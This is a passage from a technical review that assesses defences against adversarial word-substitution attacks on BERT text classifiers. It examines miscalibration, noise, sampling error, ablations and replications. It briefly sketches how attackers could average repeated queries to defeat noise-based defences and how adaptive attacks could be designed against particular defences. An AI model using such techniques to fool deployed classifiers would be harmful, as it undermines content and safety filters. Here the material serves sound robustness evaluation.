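| Attack | In DTRL's training? | BERT (%) | DTRL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Yes | 17.7 | 40.8 |
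| TextFooler | Yes | 4.4 | 17.8 |
| PWWS | No | 12.3 | 20.3 |
| TextBugger | No | 28.2 | 30.0 |
| Improved genetic attack | No | 12.1 | 13.9 |
| Particle swarm attack | No | 7.9 | 9.7 |

The gain is 1.8 points against three of the unfamiliar attacks, which is small enough to be due to chance. On MR, the gains are larger against the genetic attack (18.9 points) and PWWS (15.3), but only about 2 points against the other two. Zhao and Mao conclude that DTRL's robustness carries over to other perturbation sets. It does in some cases, but a reader who saw only the results for the two familiar attacks would expect much larger gains.

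### Scores that mislead the search

TextFooler relies on changes in the correct label's score at every step, so it has little to go on if the score hardly moves. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed how much this matters by making a classifier overconfident without changing any of its predictions. They divided its raw scores l by a small number T, called the temperature, before the softmax:

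P(c|x) = exp(l_c / T) / Σ exp(l_i / T)

Changing the temperature T doesn't change which label has the highest raw score, but a small T pushes that label's probability towards 1. Suppose there are two labels, the correct one's raw score is 4 higher, and deleting a word cuts the lead to 3. At T = 1, the probability of the correct label falls from 0.982 to 0.953, which shows that the word matters. At T = 0.1, both probabilities are so close to 1 that they round to exactly 1 in 32-bit floating point, so the word appears to have no effect.

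The remedy is to calibrate the scores. The evaluator finds the temperature at which the probabilities best fit a set of labelled texts, attacks the rescaled model, and then tests the original model on the altered texts. Raina and colleagues used this method on MR with DeBERTa, another relative of BERT.

| Attack | Original scores (%) | Overconfident scores (%) | Overconfident, after calibration (%) |
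|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17.8 | 54.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepWordBug | 20.1 | 65.6 | 21.6 |
| BAE | 31.4 | 37.7 | 31.4 |

The apparent 37-point gain under TextFooler is larger than most gains reported for text defences on short reviews, but it disappears completely. Overconfidence can also arise by accident. One adversarial training method, which rescales gradients during training, raised accuracy under TextFooler to 56.5%, but calibration brought it back to 18.4%. Standard adversarial training avoided this problem because it left the model's average confidence almost unchanged.

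Measuring calibration would be an easy check on the bottleneck and two-branch defences. In all three of Zhao and Mao's sample sentences, DTRL's probability for the correct label rounds to 1.00 both before and after the attack. An overconfident classifier would produce the same numbers, but three examples rounded to two decimals can't show that DTRL is overconfident.

Random noise can hide the same information. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes AdvFooler, a defence that adds fresh Gaussian noise to the input of every layer each time the classifier runs. It needs no retraining, so what the classifier has learned does not change. Hoang and colleagues prove that, when the noise is small, a word's importance score becomes a random number centred on its true value, with a spread that grows with the noise. The noise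 rarely changes the predicted label, because the correct label usually leads by a wide margin, but it can easily change how the words rank by importance.

For example, suppose two words have true importance scores of 0.10 and 0.04, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.1. A single measurement of each word ranks them in the wrong order about a third of the time. But because the noise is centred on zero, an attacker can reduce it by averaging repeated measurements. With 25 measurements per word, the standard deviation of the average drops to 0.02 and the order is wrong less than 2% of the time. An attack that normally takes 166 queries would then take about 4,150. A real attacker might find that too slow or conspicuous, but a researcher testing a defence only needs more computer time.

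A defence that only scrambled TextFooler's ranking could score well above DisIB's 31.4% on MR, since undefended BERT was 68.3% accurate there when Jin and colleagues replaced words at random.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analysed a defence that adds noise to each query. They found that it works better when its noise is large compared with the changes the attacker uses to probe the model, even if the attacker adapts to it. Fine-tuning on noisy data let them use more noise with less harm to clean accuracy. DisIB's training is similar in that its decoder learns to predict the label from a noisy representation.

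It is unclear whether DisIB still adds noise after training. Xu and colleagues state only that the encoder and decoder remain active at inference, so the decoder could use either the encoder's output directly or a noisy sample. They promise to release the code, which would answer the question. Anyone with the trained model could also check by classifying the same text twice and comparing the scores.

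Accuracy under attack can depend on whether a bottleneck is tested with its mean representation or with an average over noisy draws. Korshunova and colleagues tested their image bottlenecks both ways, using 12 draws for the average, and got different accuracies.

Noise can also make a defence look worse than it is. TextFooler stops as soon as a substitution produces the wrong label, and with a noisy classifier this may happen by chance. If each query has a 1% chance of a random error, 100 queries have a 63% chance of producing at least one error. To measure a noisy classifier fairly, an evaluator should classify each final text many times.

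Query counts don't resolve the ambiguity. Xu and colleagues treat a higher count as a sign of robustness, but noise that misdirects the attack's search also raises the count. The count tends to rise with accuracy under attack anyway, because an attack keeps trying the remaining words until it succeeds or runs out.

### Attacks designed for the defence

An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works. In image recognition, adaptive attacks have repeatedly broken defences that withstood standard attacks, often reducing their accuracy to a small fraction of the published figure or to zero. Many of those defences had only made gradients useless to the attacker.

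Even undefended models can look robust to a standard attack. Some of Korshunova and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 networks had higher accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack than a well-known adversarially trained network, which scores 45.8%. A stronger combination of attacks cut the undefended networks' accuracy to zero.

Researchers have proposed simple checks for this problem. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022), which defends image classifiers, confirms that one-step attacks do less damage than 20-step ones, and black-box attacks less than white-box ones, and that accuracy falls to chance or zero when the attack has no limit. It also refers to a test against an adaptive attack. These checks are useful but not sufficient. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a noise-injecting image defence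 that passes a similar list of five checks, although its robustness comes mainly from obscured gradients. The paper recommends adding attacks that average over the defence's randomness.

A brief literature search found no adaptive attack in any paper on bottleneck or disentanglement defences for text. Zhang and colleagues, Zhao and Mao, and Xu and colleagues all use standard attacks from the TextAttack toolkit. These attacks search for new examples against each defended model, which is a harder test than reusing texts made to fool BERT, but they search in the same way whatever the defence.

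Adaptive attacks would not be difficult to build. Against the IB layer or DisIB, an attacker with access to the model could switch off any noise and choose the substitutions that move the kept representation furthest towards the other class, instead of relying on the final probabilities. DTRL may have a different weakness, because its BERT has learned to recognise text from two attacks. An attacker could accept only substitutions that the discarded branch classifies as natural. DTRL's accuracy should then fall sharply if its robustness depends on detecting attacks, but the restriction should weaken the attack if the kept branch relies on robust features.

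### Sampling error and model selection

Attacks are slow, so researchers usually run them on a sample of the test set. If a classifier's true accuracy under attack is p and the sample contains n texts, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

When accuracy under attack is 30%, its standard error is 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 texts, 2.0 with 500 and 3.2 with 200. About 95% of samples give a result within two standard errors of the true value, so a score of 30% on 200 texts is compatible with a true accuracy between about 24% and 36%.

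The main gains over undefended BERT are far larger than the sampling error, but many differences between defences are not. Zhang and colleagues attacked 200 IMDB reviews with TextFooler. The IB layer scored 52.2%, and SMART, which trains a model to give stable predictions when its embeddings change slightly, scored 48.2%. If the two models had been tested on separate samples, the standard error of that difference would be about 5 points. It is probably smaller here, because both models presumably faced the same reviews and some reviews are easy to attack whatever the model. Zhang and colleagues averaged three training runs, which reduces the effect of the random starting point. If all the runs used the same reviews, averaging does not reduce the error from the choice of reviews.

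A stronger attack can make a comparison clearer. On SST-2 under TextFooler, the IB layer leads the next best defence, TA-VAT, by 3.0 points with the cap, or 1.4 standard errors for separate samples. Without the cap, it leads by 6.6 points, or 3.9 standard errors.

Results also vary when a model is retrained. In Raina and colleagues' tests under TextFooler, the spread between training runs was ±0.5 points for the undefended model and ±2.2 points for ASCC, one of the adversarial training methods Zhao and Mao compared.

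Zhao and Mao's results have another problem. They state that they used the test set to select the most accurate model, but a test set gives an unbiased estimate only if it plays no part in that choice. If a researcher trains 20 equally good models and measures each with an independent standard error of 1.4 points, the best will appear about 2.6 points better than it is. The bias is smaller when all the models are tested on the same texts, and the competing methods benefited from the same procedure, so selection can't explain DTRL's lead of 7 to 14 points. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing their settings on separate development data.

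Xu and colleagues' tests of DTRL partly check its published results. On SST-2, they found almost the same accuracy under TextFooler as the published figure, but 26.5% instead of 40.8% under DeepWordBug and 88.7% instead of 92.2% on clean text. The 14-point gap under DeepWordBug is too large for selection alone to explain. Xu and colleagues used released code and the recommended settings for the competing methods, but they may have tuned those methods less carefully than their own.

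### Certified robustness

A certificate is a proof that no text in the perturbation set changes the classifier's prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that a classifier gets right with such a proof. It is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Noise and overconfidence can't inflate certified accuracy, because it doesn't depend on a search. Zhang and colleagues, Zhao and Mao, and Xu and colleagues report no certified accuracy for their own defences. The uncapped SST-2 test shows that the IB layer's worst-case accuracy over the texts TextFooler is allowed to produce is at most about 21%, but no reported result shows how much lower it could be.

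Interval bound propagation is one way to obtain a certificate. The method is easy for a classifier that adds up a score for each word. Suppose three words contribute 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 towards "positive", and their least favourable permitted synonyms contribute 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. The total can't fall below 1.3, so no combination of synonyms makes it negative. In a deep network, the method calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit can take and passes these ranges from layer to layer. The ranges quickly become too wide because the calculation ignores connections between units. For example, v − v is always 0, but if v lies between −1 and 1, subtracting the ranges gives −2 to 2. To get useful proofs, researchers have to train the network to keep its ranges narrow, which restricts what it can learn.

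Randomised smoothing, the other main approach, classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and takes a vote. If the majority is large enough, no permitted substitution can reverse it. The method works with almost any network, but each prediction requires many runs.

Zhang and colleagues note that certified training lowers clean accuracy and doesn't extend to every kind of attack. A certificate for a list of synonyms doesn't cover misspellings. Xu and colleagues' results for RSMI, a 2023 method that combines randomised smoothing with masking, give some idea of how much accuracy is lost. RSMI's clean accuracy on SST-2 was 86.1%, compared with 91.6% for BERT, although it lost less than 2 points on the other three datasets. Running TextFooler on 1,000 MR reviews took 5,666 seconds with RSMI and 351 with DisIB. RSMI was also less accurate than DisIB under TextFooler on all four datasets,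 but accuracy under attack doesn't show which method would have the better guarantee.

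## Which part of the training produces the gain

Zhao and Mao conclude that discarding non-robust features is "critical" for robustness. High scores for the complete defence can't establish this, because DTRL and DisIB also change the training data, the width of the representation or the amount of noise. Researchers usually test which change matters with an ablation study, in which they remove one component at a time, retrain the model and measure how far its score falls. Zhao and Mao report such a study for DTRL, and Xu and colleagues do so for DisIB.

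### Taking DTRL apart

DTRL adds adversarial examples, the attack-detecting branch and the discriminator to ordinary fine-tuning. In Zhao and Mao's ablation on SST-2, accuracy under DeepWordBug is 17.7% for BERT, 24.4% with adversarial examples alone (ADA) and 40.8% for full DTRL. Under TextFooler, these three models score 4.4%, 8.3% and 17.8%. A fourth model, DisenIB, reconstructs the input instead of detecting attacks, and scores 29.8% under DeepWordBug and 8.7% under TextFooler.

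Under both attacks, adding adversarial examples alone (ADA) produces about 29% of DTRL's gain over BERT. The other 71% must come from one or more of the other differences between DTRL and ADA. DTRL has the attack-detecting branch and the discriminator, classifies from 24 numbers instead of 768, follows a different training schedule, and may learn the task from clean texts only.

The discriminator is supposed to separate the features, but Zhao and Mao did not test DTRL with the attack-detecting branch and without the discriminator. That version might do nearly as well as the full DTRL, because the shared BERT and the narrow kept branch could each improve robustness even if the features were not separated.

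The four models also differ in more than which parts they include, because Zhao and Mao took the figures from their main comparison of defences, in which each method had its own settings. The DisenIB result is especially hard to interpret. DisenIB was designed for images, so Zhao and Mao replaced its image decoder with a recurrent network trained to reproduce the sentence, and they acknowledge that the decoder's loss was difficult to balance against the others. They infer from DTRL's lead over DisenIB that adversarial examples contain more non-robust features than ordinary texts do, but a badly balanced loss could explain the lead just as well.

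### Taking DisIB apart

Xu and colleagues' ablation removes the reconstructor, the discriminator, or the whole discarded branch. Removing the whole branch gives a version without separation, in which only the kept encoder and its decoder remain and are trained to predict the label from a noisy representation. The paper doesn't name the dataset used for the ablation, but the full model's scores are within 0.4 points of the paper's main SST-2 results, so the table below includes undefended BERT's SST-2 scores. Each cell gives percent accuracy under attack.

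| Version | TextFooler | TextBugger | DeepWordBug | PWWS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended BERT | 5.6 | 27.5 | 17.1 | 12.9 | 15.8 |
| DisIB without the discarded branch | 27.4 | 41.9 | 36.9 | 33.2 | 34.9 |
| DisIB without the discriminator | 24.7 | 40.0 | 35.4 | 31.4 | 32.9 |
| DisIB without the reconstructor | 23.5 | 37.9 | 38.2 | 29.9 | 32.4 |
| Full DisIB | 29.3 | 43.8 | 40.0 | 36.4 | 37.4 |

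The full model gains 21.6 points over BERT on average, and the version without the discarded branch gains 19.1. Nearly nine tenths of the improvement therefore remains when the model has no second branch for separating features. Xu and colleagues nevertheless say this experiment demonstrates that the two-branch design is necessary. They report a loss of 2.0 points from removing the branch and 3.6 from removing the discriminator, but the scores in their table give 2.5 and 4.5.

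The branch may also have lowered clean accuracy. The published attack success rates imply that full DisIB was about 88.8% accurate before the attacks, and the version without the discarded branch about 91.3%. If both versions were tested on the same sentences, the branch raised accuracy under attack by 2.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by about as much.

The discarded branch looks slightly more useful when measured by attack success rate instead of accuracy. The four attacks succeed on average 82.8% of the time against BERT, 61.9% against DisIB without the discarded branch, and 57.9% against full DisIB. The last average uses 55% for DeepWordBug because the printed rate, 15.9%, is probably a misprint, since it would imply a clean accuracy of only 48%. DisIB without the branch still achieves 84% of the full model's reduction in attack success.

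### Are the last 2.5 points real?

The full model leads the version without the discarded branch by 1.9 to 3.2 points, depending on the attack. With 1,000 sentences per attack, the standard error of each lead is about 2 points if the two versions were tested on separate samples, so none of the four leads is convincing alone. Their average is more reliable, to a degree that depends on how often the attacks succeed on the same sentences. It would be 2.3 standard errors if the attacks' outcomes were unrelated and 1.2 if they always succeeded on the same sentences.

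Retraining itself adds variation, which ranged from 0.5 to 2.2 points in Raina and colleagues' tests. Xu and colleagues report a single figure for each version, without a measure of spread.

The ablation gives a rough idea of how large this variation might be. The prediction loss trains the kept encoder, the reconstruction loss trains the discarded one, and only the discriminator's loss depends on both. If the two encoders share no parameters, as the paper's description suggests, then without the discriminator the kept branch should learn exactly as it would if the discarded branch did not exist. But the version without the discriminator scored 2.0 points lower on average than the version without the discarded branch, and lower under all four attacks. This difference, which should be due only to chance, is almost as large as the one Xu and colleagues attribute to the discarded branch.

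The version without only the reconstructor scored 2.5 points below the one with no discarded branch. Ning and colleagues suggest that without the reconstructor, the discarded branch could output just random noise, in which case removing the reconstructor should not do much harm either. The gap could also be due to chance, or competition between the encoders and the discriminator may have disrupted training.

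The full model beat all three reduced versions under every attack. If the three are in effect the same noisy classifier trained three times, the full model should be compared with their average of 33.4%, which makes its lead 4.0 points instead of 2.5. That would make it more plausible that separation helps, though the noisy classifier would still account for about four fifths of the gain over BERT. But the wins under the four attacks are not independent evidence, because all four attacks test a single trained model, and a lucky training run would raise all its scores together. If separation had no effect, the full model would still have a one in four chance of being the best of the four models.

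### A classifier trained with noise

Without the discarded branch, the defence is very simple, with no adversarial examples and no penalty on information in its loss. In Xu and colleagues' SST-2 tests, this classifier averages 34.9%, compared with 31.9% for the IB layer and 26.3% for DTRL, and it scores higher than both under each of the four attacks. The comparison favours it somewhat, because Xu and colleagues tuned the noise for DisIB but used the recommended settings for the other methods.

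Noise could improve robustness without making the classifier discard features, either by making the decoder more stable or, if it is still added after training, by scrambling the scores that guide an attack. Hoang and colleagues' AdvFooler shows how large the scrambling effect can be. It adds noise without retraining, so the classifier can't learn to ignore features, yet BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 11.9% to 49.1% on IMDB and from 36.8% to 50.1% on AG News. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who averages repeated queries.

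The feature explanation could still be right, because training with noise may discard features too. A network that has to predict the label through heavy noise may give up weak, unreliable cues and rely on a few strong ones, as an information bottleneck is supposed to make it do. The ablation doesn't rule this out, but it does show that most of DisIB's gain on this dataset doesn't depend on a second branch, a reconstructor or a discriminator, the parts Xu and colleagues added to separate the features.

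Adversarial training contributed more than separation did. Xu and colleagues combined DisIB with FreeLB, a method that perturbs word embeddings during training, and DisIB's average on SST-2 rose from 37.4% to about 52%. Adding FreeLB raised the IB layer's average by only 0.3 points, so DisIB may have some property that makes adversarial training more effective. They did not combine FreeLB with the version that has no discarded branch, which would have shown whether that property is the separation or the noise.

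### DTRL under attacks it did not train on

A classifier that had discarded non-robust features should resist a range of attacks, including those missing from its training data. Zhao and Mao tested DTRL against four other attacks on all three of their datasets. On SST-2, DTRL gained 8 points against PWWS but only 1.8 against each of the others, which is little evidence of such broad resistance. The gains varied much more on MR. The table gives percent accuracy under attack for BERT and DTRL.

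| Attack | Where its replacements come from | MR, BERT → DTRL | SNLI, BERT → DTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | Misspellings and synonyms | 24.4 → 26.6 | 2.5 → 7.8 |
| Particle swarm attack (PSO) | HowNet, a database of word meanings | 5.8 → 7.7 | 6.3 → 7.9 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 9.3 → 24.6 | 1.3 → 6.2 |
| Improved genetic attack | The same word vectors as TextFooler | 8.6 → 27.5 | 0.8 → 5.5 |

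DTRL scored higher than BERT in all 12 combinations of dataset and attack, though Zhao and Mao caution that this does not guarantee an improvement against every attack. The PWWS result on MR is the best evidence that the robustness transfers, because PWWS takes its synonyms from a source that DTRL's training attacks did not use. The genetic attack is a weaker test because, although it searches differently from TextFooler, it uses the same kind of word vectors to find synonyms, so many of its substitutes may have appeared in DTRL's training data.

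The TextBugger results are harder to reconcile with the feature explanation. DTRL's training included both kinds of edit that TextBugger combines. If the branch it keeps no longer depended on features that such edits can reverse, TextBugger should have become much less effective. But on MR, DTRL's accuracy under TextBugger was only 2.2 points higher than BERT's, about one standard error.

These tests also leave out ADA and compare DTRL only with undefended BERT, so the robustness that did transfer could have come from the adversarial examples in the training data rather than from the two branches.

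### When other researchers repeat the tests

Xu and colleagues retrained DTRL and several other defences to compare them with DisIB. The next table gives DTRL's gain over undefended BERT, in percentage points, in the original tests and in Xu and colleagues' tests. Comparing gains instead of raw scores accounts for some of the differences between the two sets of tests.

| Attack | MR, original | MR, repeated | SST-2, original | SST-2, repeated |
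|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 19.7 | 1.6 | 23.1 | 9.4 |
| TextFooler | 14.9 | 4.4 | 13.4 | 12.1 |
| PWWS | 15.3 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| TextBugger | 2.2 | −5.9 | 1.8 | 6.5 |

On SST-2 the average gain is similar in both, at 11.6 and 10.5 points, though it is divided very differently among the attacks. On MR the average gain falls from 13.0 points to 1.4, and most of the improvement against DeepWordBug disappears, although DeepWordBug is one of the two attacks that DTRL normally trains on.

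The original MR result may still be right. DTRL's clean accuracy on MR was also 4.3 points lower in the repeated tests, so Xu and colleagues may not have trained it as well. They also cite Zhao and Mao's 2024 journal version, which may have come with different code. DTRL did well in their tests on two datasets that the 2022 paper did not use. Under TextFooler, it was 69.5% accurate on AG News, compared with 18.0% for BERT, and 42.7% accurate on IMDB, compared with 1.2% for BERT. DTRL can evidently make BERT much harder to fool, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the dataset and on who trains the model.

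Several of the retrained models appear to have failed before any attack began. The IB layer with DistilBERT reached only 43.5% clean accuracy on AG News. InfoBERT's clean accuracy was 68.4% on MR, where Zhao and Mao had obtained 88.4%, and 78.6% on IMDB, where both Zhang and colleagues and Hoang and colleagues reached almost 92%. DTRL with RoBERTa also had low clean accuracy on AG News, at 82.5%. DisIB's lead over these models is therefore weak evidence that separation helps.

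Hoang and colleagues also tested InfoBERT on AG News, where the other two results conflict. They found a gain over BERT of 10.7 points under TextFooler, close to the 10.2 that Xu and colleagues found but far below Zhang and colleagues' 55.9.

The IB layer, which has no discarded branch and no discriminator, is the defence that other researchers reproduced most closely. With BERT under TextFooler, their scores were within about 5 points of Zhang and colleagues' on all three datasets that the two papers share, using the uncapped results for SST-2.

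### Experiments that could decide

The feature explanation is still reasonable for some of these results, including DTRL's lead over ADA, whose cause no published experiment has identified. Three kinds of control would help, and all of them can use existing methods.

The most direct test is to remove only the separation and keep the noise and the width the same. For DTRL, this means training one version with the attack-detecting branch but no discriminator, and another with only a kept branch of 24 numbers and the same training texts. As a placebo, researchers could also train the full model with randomly shuffled attack labels, which would keep every component but give the discarded branch nothing real to learn. If the placebo were as robust as DTRL, knowing which texts were attacked could not be what makes DTRL robust.

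For DisIB, the version without the discarded branch already exists, but it needs several training runs and a noise level tuned for it, since Xu and colleagues do not report retuning the noise. The scores of the three reduced versions have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If retraining typically produces that much variation, five runs of each version would reduce the standard error of the difference to about 0.8, small enough to distinguish a real 2.5-point lead from chance. Zhang and colleagues came closest to such a control when they varied β while keeping the IB layer's width fixed.

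Another control would test the discarded branch alone by freezing the trained encoders, training a new classifier to predict the task label from that branch, and testing it on clean and attacked texts. If the branch held useful non-robust features, the classifier would do well on clean reviews and badly on attacked ones. If it did no better than chance on clean reviews, the branch would hold no label information the classifier could use, and the defence could not have worked by moving useful non-robust features there. Pan and colleagues ran this test on clean images of handwritten digits and found accuracy at chance, but neither Zhao and Mao's 2022 paper nor Xu and colleagues' paper includes an equivalent for text.

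*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies a related test, used earlier by Ilyas and colleagues, to medical images by training a new classifier on non-robust features alone. The test would be easier to run with a two-branch model, whose representation is already split.

The remaining control is to measure how far each branch moves when an attack changes the text. *Subspace Defense* (Zheng, Zhou et al., 2024) made a similar measurement on the sentence vectors of a fine-tuned language model. It used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, on SST-2 sentences and their adversarial versions. The clean vectors varied mainly in a few directions, as did the changes that the attacks caused, and the two sets of directions overlapped little. Keeping only the main directions of the clean vectors kept clean accuracy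 high and raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack, but keeping the main directions of the adversarial vectors did not help.

This is some of the better evidence that discarding part of a representation can help, because the projection involves no noise and no retraining. But it is unclear whether TextFooler attacked the projected model directly or the researchers reused texts that had fooled the original model. Reused texts would make the projection look more effective than it is, as they did for InfoBERT. The discarded directions might also contain only the disturbance that an unusual word causes, rather than useful non-robust features.

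For a two-branch defence, researchers could measure how far an attack moves each branch and divide that by the usual distance between texts of different classes, much as Crawford and colleagues did with predictions. A branch with a constant value would never move, so they would also have to measure each branch's accuracy. *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data* (2025) likewise defines robust features as both predictive and little changed by an attack.

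In DTRL, the discarded branch's output will almost certainly change a lot under attack, because that branch is trained to tell attacked text from clean text, so the kept branch is the informative one to measure. If separation works, the kept branch's output should change less under attack than that of an equally narrow branch trained without the discriminator, and it should predict the label at least as well.

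## Defences that do not try to separate features

Several defences that never try to identify non-robust features do about as well as those that do, although few tests allow a fair comparison. If discarding such features were critical for robustness, as Zhao and Mao conclude, defences that never try to identify them should do clearly worse.

### Adversarial training on word embeddings

The text defences often compare themselves with three kinds of adversarial training, which all perturb word embeddings. The text version of PGD repeats the steps used for images, but on a perturbation δ of the embeddings:

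δ ← the nearest point within the limit to δ + α · g/‖g‖

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings and α is the step size. With PGD, the model trains only on the perturbation from the last step. FreeLB takes similar steps but trains on the perturbation from every step, so the model learns from several points around each text. TA-VAT stores a perturbation for every word in the vocabulary and uses these as the starting point for its next search, which works better than starting from random noise.

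Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, tested all three on SST-2 with the TextAttack toolkit's default settings, whereas Zhang and colleagues had used the 15% cap on changed words. Each cell gives percent accuracy on clean text, then under TextFooler.

| Training | With the 15% cap | With default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.2 / 25.3 | 92.1 / 6.3 |
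| PGD | 93.5 / 27.9 | 91.2 / 12.6 |
| FreeLB | 93.9 / 29.5 | 92.2 / 10.8 |
| TA-VAT | 93.6 / 34.6 | 90.5 / 12.2 |

These gains are modest, and the IB layer and DisIB both do better on SST-2. Adversarial training is much more competitive on long reviews. In Xu and colleagues' IMDB tests, TA-VAT was 55.6% accurate under TextFooler, which was 13 points above DTRL, 2 below the IB layer and 16 below DisIB. TA-VAT also beat DTRL on IMDB under TextBugger and DeepWordBug, but not under PWWS. On AG News, DTRL beat TA-VAT under all four attacks.

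Zhang and colleagues report AG News results under TextFooler of 59.0% for PGD and 56.7% for TA-VAT, compared with 9.1% for BERT. These results need some caution, because the attacks on PGD and TA-VAT probably ran with different settings or on different texts from the attacks on the other models. DeepWordBug's query count depends mostly on the number of words in a text, yet it averaged about 105 queries against BERT and FreeLB, 255 against PGD and 260 against TA-VAT.

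Adversarial training may discard non-robust features without a second branch, since the adversarial loss penalises reliance on them. But this works only for features that the training perturbations disrupt, and perturbations confined to a small region around a word's embedding may not reach its synonyms. Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue in *SemRoDe* that word substitutions often move an embedding beyond the limit used in training. If swapping "slow" for "unhurried" does so, the adversarial loss does not penalise the classifier for treating the two words differently.

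Raising the limit can also let an attack change the meaning of the text. Formento and colleagues let an embedding attack take about 30 large steps on a news item about Tiger Woods, then looked up the nearest real words. "Already lost out on the majors" had become "strong lost partners love the majors". Training on such perturbations teaches the classifier to give the old label to a text that may mean something else. The researchers found that too many steps made adversarial training less effective.

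Xu and colleagues describe adversarial training as moving the decision boundary away from the training examples. The classifier could then keep all its features and still tolerate larger changes in them. Zhang and colleagues' tests give this view some support, because none of the three methods lowered clean accuracy on any dataset. A classifier that lost useful features and gained nothing else should become less accurate. However, perturbing the embeddings also reduces overfitting, which could hide such a loss.

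### Combining defences

If the IB layer and FreeLB remove the same features, using both should work little better than using the more effective one. If they act on unrelated weaknesses, the shares of successful attacks that each leaves should multiply. On IMDB, for example, TextFooler succeeds 99.1% of the time against BERT alone, 42.4% against BERT with the IB layer and 58.1% against BERT with FreeLB. The IB layer therefore leaves 43% of the successful attacks and FreeLB leaves 59%, so together they would leave 25% if they were unrelated. The table compares this prediction with Zhang and colleagues' results for the combined model.

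| TextFooler's success rate (%) | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 72.7 | 90.4 | 99.1 |
| FreeLB | 68.5 | 85.7 | 58.1 |
| IB layer | 59.9 | 27.2 | 42.4 |
| Both, predicted if unrelated | 56.4 | 25.8 | 24.9 |
| Both, measured | 56.8 | 25.0 | 30.1 |

The measured rates are close to the prediction on SST-2 and AG News, but FreeLB contributes so little there that the two hypotheses' predictions differ by only a few points. On IMDB, which is more informative, adding FreeLB to the IB layer raised accuracy under TextFooler from 52.2% to 64.3%, so the two defences evidently don't do exactly the same thing. But Zhang and colleagues attacked only 200 reviews, and when Xu and colleagues repeated the combination, accuracy fell from 57.4% to 54.5%, and also fell under the other three attacks. Across all their datasets and attacks, FreeLB added an average of 3.2 points to the IB layer.

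DisIB benefited much more from FreeLB, which raised its accuracy in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, by 11.1 points on average. Under TextFooler on SST-2, accuracy rose from 29.1% to 45.7%, and clean accuracy rose by 1.3 points.

The gain from combining DisIB with FreeLB casts doubt on the claim that DisIB fully separates robust features from non-robust ones. If the branch DisIB keeps contained no non-robust features, FreeLB's adversarial training would have none to suppress. Either many remain in that branch, or FreeLB helps in some other way, such as by moving the decision boundary. Both explanations are plausible, and neither suggests that discarding features is the only way to make a classifier robust. The combined results can't distinguish between them, because two defences that each removed a different half of the non-robust features would also work better together than alone.

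### Removing the leading direction

Wang, Xiao and colleagues' own defence, PURE, discards part of the representation without asking whether it is robust. At BERT's last layer, a text of n word pieces is a table X with n rows and 768 columns. PURE finds the direction v along which the rows are largest overall, called the top principal component, and subtracts each row's share of it:

X ← X − (Xv)vᵀ

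Suppose a text has two pieces with the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1). The leading direction is (1, 0), and subtracting each vector's component along it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). This removes the large component the pieces share and keeps the one that distinguishes them. PURE then combines the resulting vectors into one sentence vector by applying a form of attention with no trainable parameters and then averaging. It calculates the leading direction, v, separately for each text, and the model is fine-tuned as usual with this step in place. Training uses no attacked texts, attack labels or mutual information.

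Removing this direction is meant to spread BERT's vectors more evenly. The vectors tend to crowd around a few directions, and very common words lie close to the leading one. Wang, Xiao and colleagues suggest that attackers exploit these predictable directions, and that a more even spread makes the decision boundary more stable.

The closest comparison with a separation method is between PURE and DisIB. The tests of PURE and Xu and colleagues' tests of DisIB share two datasets and three attacks, and undefended BERT scores about the same in both on SST-2. Both use TextAttack, and neither paper states a limit on how many words an attack can change. The table gives percent accuracy under attack.

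| Dataset and attack | BERT → PURE | BERT → DisIB |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, TextFooler | 6.3 → 30.4 | 5.6 → 29.1 |
| SST-2, TextBugger | 30.4 → 47.2 | 27.5 → 43.9 |
| SST-2, PWWS | 13.8 → 36.0 | 12.9 → 36.0 |
| MR, TextFooler | 5.4 → 25.9 | 8.7 → 31.4 |
| MR, TextBugger | 24.9 → 40.1 | 31.3 → 40.7 |
| MR, PWWS | 13.2 → 31.6 | 16.0 → 43.0 |

On SST-2, DisIB and PURE both gain 21.0 points on average. On MR, DisIB gains 19.7 and PURE 18.0, and DisIB's lead comes mainly from the PWWS attack. PURE therefore does nearly as well as DisIB, which is built to separate non-robust features, without trying to find them.

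PURE could still be discarding non-robust features by accident, if they happen to lie along the leading direction it removes. In its ablation, however, most of the gain also depended on how the model combines the word vectors, so this would be only part of the explanation. On SST-2 under TextFooler, removing the direction without the special attention step gave 10.3% accuracy, only 4 points above BERT. The attention step alone gave 16.1%, and the two together gave 30.4%.

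Randomness also contributes to PURE's accuracy under attack. PURE normally estimates the leading direction with a fast method that starts from random vectors. Replacing this with an exact calculation lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 30.4% to 24.5%. Wang, Xiao and colleagues speculate that the unpredictable result makes attacks harder to construct. If so, some of the 6-point difference may come from randomness disrupting the attack's search rather than from a more robust classifier.

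### Denoising the representation

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DiffuseDef*, add a small network that tries to clean BERT's representation before the classifier uses it. It borrows its training from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Starting from the representation h of a clean text, training adds random noise ε:

h_t = √a_t · h + √(1 − a_t) · ε

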